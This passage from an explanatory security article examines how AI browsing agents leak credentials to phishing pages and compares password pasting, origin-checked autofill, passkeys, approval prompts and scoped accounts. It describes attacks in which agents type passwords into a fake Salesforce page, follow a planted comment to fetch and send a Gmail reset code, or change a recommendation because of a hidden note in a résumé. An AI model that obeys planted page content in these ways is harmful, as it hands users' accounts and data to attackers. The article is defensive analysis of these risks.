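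Users can bypass the check themselves. 1P_Blake, a community manager at 1Password, acknowledges in *Introducing stronger phishing protection in 1Password* that some people copy and paste the password when autofill doesn't work. 1Password now warns users who paste a password into a site that doesn't match the saved address. But a user might instead paste the password into the conversation with the agent, and the model can then type it on any page.

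Ordinary troubleshooting can also expose a password to a phishing site. If the right login doesn't appear, 1Password tells users to make sure that the saved address matches the login page, and to edit it if necessary. This is good advice when a company has moved its login page, but a user who followed it on a phishing page would add the attacker's address to the saved login, and the extension would then fill in the password there.

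### Why one-time codes can be relayed

Many accounts require a short code from an app as well as a password. The app and the site share a secret K, and both compute the code from that secret and the time t in seconds:

code = Truncate(HMAC(K, ⌊t / 30⌋))

HMAC mixes the secret with the time, and Truncate shortens the result to a few digits. The code changes every 30 seconds, so a thief can't save it for later. But the formula doesn't include the address of the page where someone types the code, so a code entered on a fake page also works on the real one.

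A phishing site can get past one-time codes by logging in to the real site at the same time as its victim. The victim types a password into the fake page, and the attacker's server enters it on the real one. When the real site asks for a code, the fake page asks the victim for it, and the server passes it on within seconds. The real site then sends a session cookie to the attacker. An agent that can read the codes would make this easier, because it answers faster than a person who has to find a phone.

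Datadog Security Labs has tracked a phishing kit that imitates 1Password's login page. The first version, from September 2025, collected only an email address. The kit has since added fields for passwords, one-time codes and recovery codes. One-time codes expire quickly, so the attackers would have to use them almost at once.

Autofill that checks a site's origin can tie one-time codes to the correct site. 1Password fills in one-time codes for Claude under the same rule as passwords, so it should withhold both from a lookalike domain. A code sent by text message lacks this protection if the user or agent types it in.

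### How a passkey works

A passkey replaces the password with a private key and a public key, which the user's device creates for that site's domain during setup. The site receives only the public key. OpenAI, which offers passkeys for its own accounts, says a passkey can be stored on a device or on a separate security key, protected by a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

The web standard for this is called WebAuthn. A login has five steps:

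1. The site sends the browser its domain and a challenge, a random value generated for this login.
2. The browser checks that the open page is allowed to use passkeys for that domain. If it isn't, the browser refuses the request.
3. The browser writes the challenge and the page's origin into a block of data.
4. The device finds the passkey for that domain, asks the user to approve, and signs the data with the private key.
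5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the origin is its own.

The signature in step 4 has this form:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

The client data contains the challenge and the origin, and the authenticator data contains a hash of the site's domain. SHA-256 is the hash function, and ‖ means the device joins the two pieces before signing them. Changing either piece makes the signature invalid.

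If a page on a lookalike domain asks for the user's salesforce.com passkey, the browser refuses in step 2. If the page asks for a passkey for its own domain, the device has none. Relaying a genuine challenge from Salesforce doesn't help the attacker, because the page is still on the wrong domain. Even if a faulty browser let the request through, the signature would cover the fake origin, and Salesforce would reject it in step 5. Reusing an old signature also fails, because each login has a new challenge.

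Passkeys are the strongest of these protections against a fake login page because they don't depend on the model's judgement, but support in agent products is patchy. 1Password's integration with Claude does not yet handle passkeys, and it may not work with buttons such as "Sign in with Google". OpenAI's description of its cloud browser mentions usernames, passwords and security codes, but not passkeys. A user who wants an agent to log in may therefore have to keep a password on an account that otherwise wouldn't need one.

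A passkey protects the account only if the attacker can't use a weaker sign-in method. On a fake page, the attacker can claim that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead. If the account also accepts a password and the agent has it, the attacker can still get in.

### What the user sees before a login

Some products leave the final decision to the user. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, OpenAI lets the user inspect the live page, the address and the form preview before entering a password. Notebookcheck reports that the new form supports password managers, and that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out logins in this browser shortly before. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how a password manager would recognise the remote site. If the password manager had access only to ChatGPT's own address, it couldn't compare the remote site's address with the saved one.

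According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Gemini in Chrome asks for confirmation before it signs in with Google Password Manager or opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks. It also tries to pause before purchases and other consequential actions. Chrome recognises the sensitive sites from a list, which would not normally include a newly registered copy of a bank's site. The agent could therefore ask before opening the real bank's site but not the fake one.

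The user can also take over the browser to enter passwords, as OpenAI advised users of its earlier ChatGPT agent to do. The user could still type the password into the attacker's page, which was the risk in Guardio's bank test. In the cloud browser, the user can take over from a phone, where a long address may be hard to read in full.

Frequent approval prompts can wear users down. Instead of approving each new site in ChatGPT's cloud browser, users can have ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI does not recommend. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that handle files, found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the agent was acting on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't tell the user enough. The reports show why some people turn prompts off, but not how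 often people stop reading them.

### Whether people catch a bad request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people review an agent's requests. They assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions, for example by sending private invoice data to an auditor who should have received only totals.

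| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When reviewers saw more information, they approved fewer unsafe requests but took about twice as long to decide. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. To spot most of the violations, reviewers had to connect several steps, whereas a wrong login address is visible in the request itself. Reviewers still approved 10 of 40 violations of that simpler kind when shown the full history, and 7 of 40 when the consequence was stated.

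These rates may be higher in ordinary use, because half the requests in the study were unsafe. Someone who has approved 200 genuine logins in a row is likely to look less carefully at the next one.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found much lower awareness among 303 people who worked with compromised agents on realistic tasks, of whom only 8.6 per cent perceived an attack. Many of the attacks, such as a hidden note in a résumé that changed the agent's recommendation, were harder to see than a wrong address. But the study was closer to how people use agents at work, because participants had no reason to expect a security test.

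Neither study asked anyone to check a login address, so it remains unknown how many people would catch a lookalike domain. Li, Dai and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt the task and be easy to verify. For logins, a prompt could show the saved address next to the current one and highlight the difference, since "Sign in to Salesforce?" alone gives the user nothing to check.

### The Salesforce login, four ways

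Suppose the agent again searches for Salesforce, clicks the ad and reaches the copied login page on vercel.app. What happens next depends on how the agent logs in.

If the password is in the prompt, the agent types it and submits the form, as it did in SquareX's demonstration. Nothing stops this, so the attacker gets the password. If Salesforce asks for a one-time code, the attacker has to relay that too, and can do so if the agent or user supplies it.

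With origin-checked autofill, the agent asks for the Salesforce login and the user may approve. The password manager finds that vercel.app doesn't match the saved address and leaves the form empty. The login attempt stops before the page receives anything, and the agent learns only that it failed. The agent might go back and find the real site, or it might ask the user for the password. If the user pastes the password into the conversation, the situation is the same as in the run where the password was in the prompt.

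If the account uses a passkey, the attack stops when the fake page requests a signature. The browser will not use the salesforce.com passkey on vercel.app, so the attacker gets nothing to relay. The page could still ask for a password, so the attack remains blocked only if the account no longer accepts passwords or neither the agent nor the user provides one.

If user confirmation is the only safeguard, the agent pauses at the fake form and shows the user the page's address. The run stops if the user notices that the address is wrong, but if the user approves, the attacker gets the password even if the model never sees it.

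Hossain and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the difference this could make. In the invented example with one theft in 4,000 tasks, a prompt that let 55 per cent of the bad logins through would lower the risk to about one in 7,300, and one that let 24.2 per cent through would lower it to about one in 16,500. Both estimates assume that people judge login addresses as well as they judged the requests in the study. Autofill and passkeys should do much better, provided that nobody goes back to typing the password.

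### Keeping the agent logged out

An agent doesn't need access to the user's email to compare flights or search for a website. If it does these tasks in a browser without the user's cookies, a malicious page can't use the agent to read accounts the user is logged in to elsewhere. OpenAI offered a logged-out mode like this in Atlas, which it has since retired. ChatGPT's cloud browser also starts without the user's logins, though it keeps new ones for later tasks.

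In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits recommends separate browsers of this kind but admits that this removes much of what makes AI browsers convenient. Users can log in again when a task requires it, but each new login risks using a fake page. The safest arrangement is probably to do open-ended searches while logged out, then open a stored address in another browser to log in.

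Chrome's agent can use the user's logins, but Chrome limits the sites where it can act. Parker describes a design with two lists of origins for each task. The agent can only read pages on the first list, but it can also click and type on pages on the second. A separate component that sees no untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant to the task. This should make it harder for a page to send the agent to the user's mailbox during an unrelated task. However, Chrome started with a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent could both read and type. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini could still read an embedded page from another site.

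### Smaller accounts and weaker tokens

The three-factor formula for theft doesn't account for some credentials being worth much more than others. A company could give the agent its own Salesforce account with permission to read sales reports but not to export the customer database. If the agent enters that password on a phishing page, the attacker can read only the reports. The company can also close the account without locking out an employee.

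Separate accounts make the agent's actions easier to identify in the logs. Okta, which sells identity management software, argues that every agent should have its own identity, limited permissions and a named person responsible for it. Giving an agent its own account is harder for private users, because many services are designed for one account per person.

An access token can give even narrower access. For example, a service might issue one that can only read a single calendar and expires after an hour, whereas a stolen password often opens the whole account until the owner changes it. The short lifetime matters less if the attacker also has a refresh token, but the limits on what the token can do still apply.

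An address check can't stop a malicious app like the one in SquareX's file-sharing demonstration, but a company can block it by allowing only apps that an administrator has approved. Neither the agent nor the employee then makes the decision. Companies have to set up such rules in advance. OpenAI, for example, leaves its "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature on for organisations that have set no policy. A person with a private account has no administrator, so the consent page is usually their last chance to refuse the app.

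### Routes that remain open

The password manager's role ends once the agent has logged in to the real site. 1Password says it does not control what an agent does inside an open session, and it does not claim to protect a computer on which an attacker can already run programs with the user's permissions. Passkeys have the same limits, since an infostealer can copy the session cookie that the site issues after a genuine login.

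Protecting the password doesn't protect other information. In CredLeakBench, agents that submitted a login to a fake page then filled in a second page that asked for identity and financial details. An agent that holds these details could give them to a fake page even if autofill had withheld the password.

Attackers can use account recovery to bypass even a strong login method. OpenAI's guidance for ChatGPT agent describes a malicious comment with instructions for the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another site, so the attacker doesn't need the old password. If a site lets people replace a lost passkey through an emailed link, access to the mailbox may be enough to take over the account.

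Trail of Bits demonstrated an attack in which a malicious page made an agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account to be their own. Autofill rules and passkeys do not prevent this because none of the user's credentials leave the browser.

Many sites still accept only a password. A password manager can keep that password off a lookalike domain, but an attacker can still use it if it leaks another way, such as through a breach of the site itself. Using a different password for each site at least keeps a leaked one from working elsewhere.
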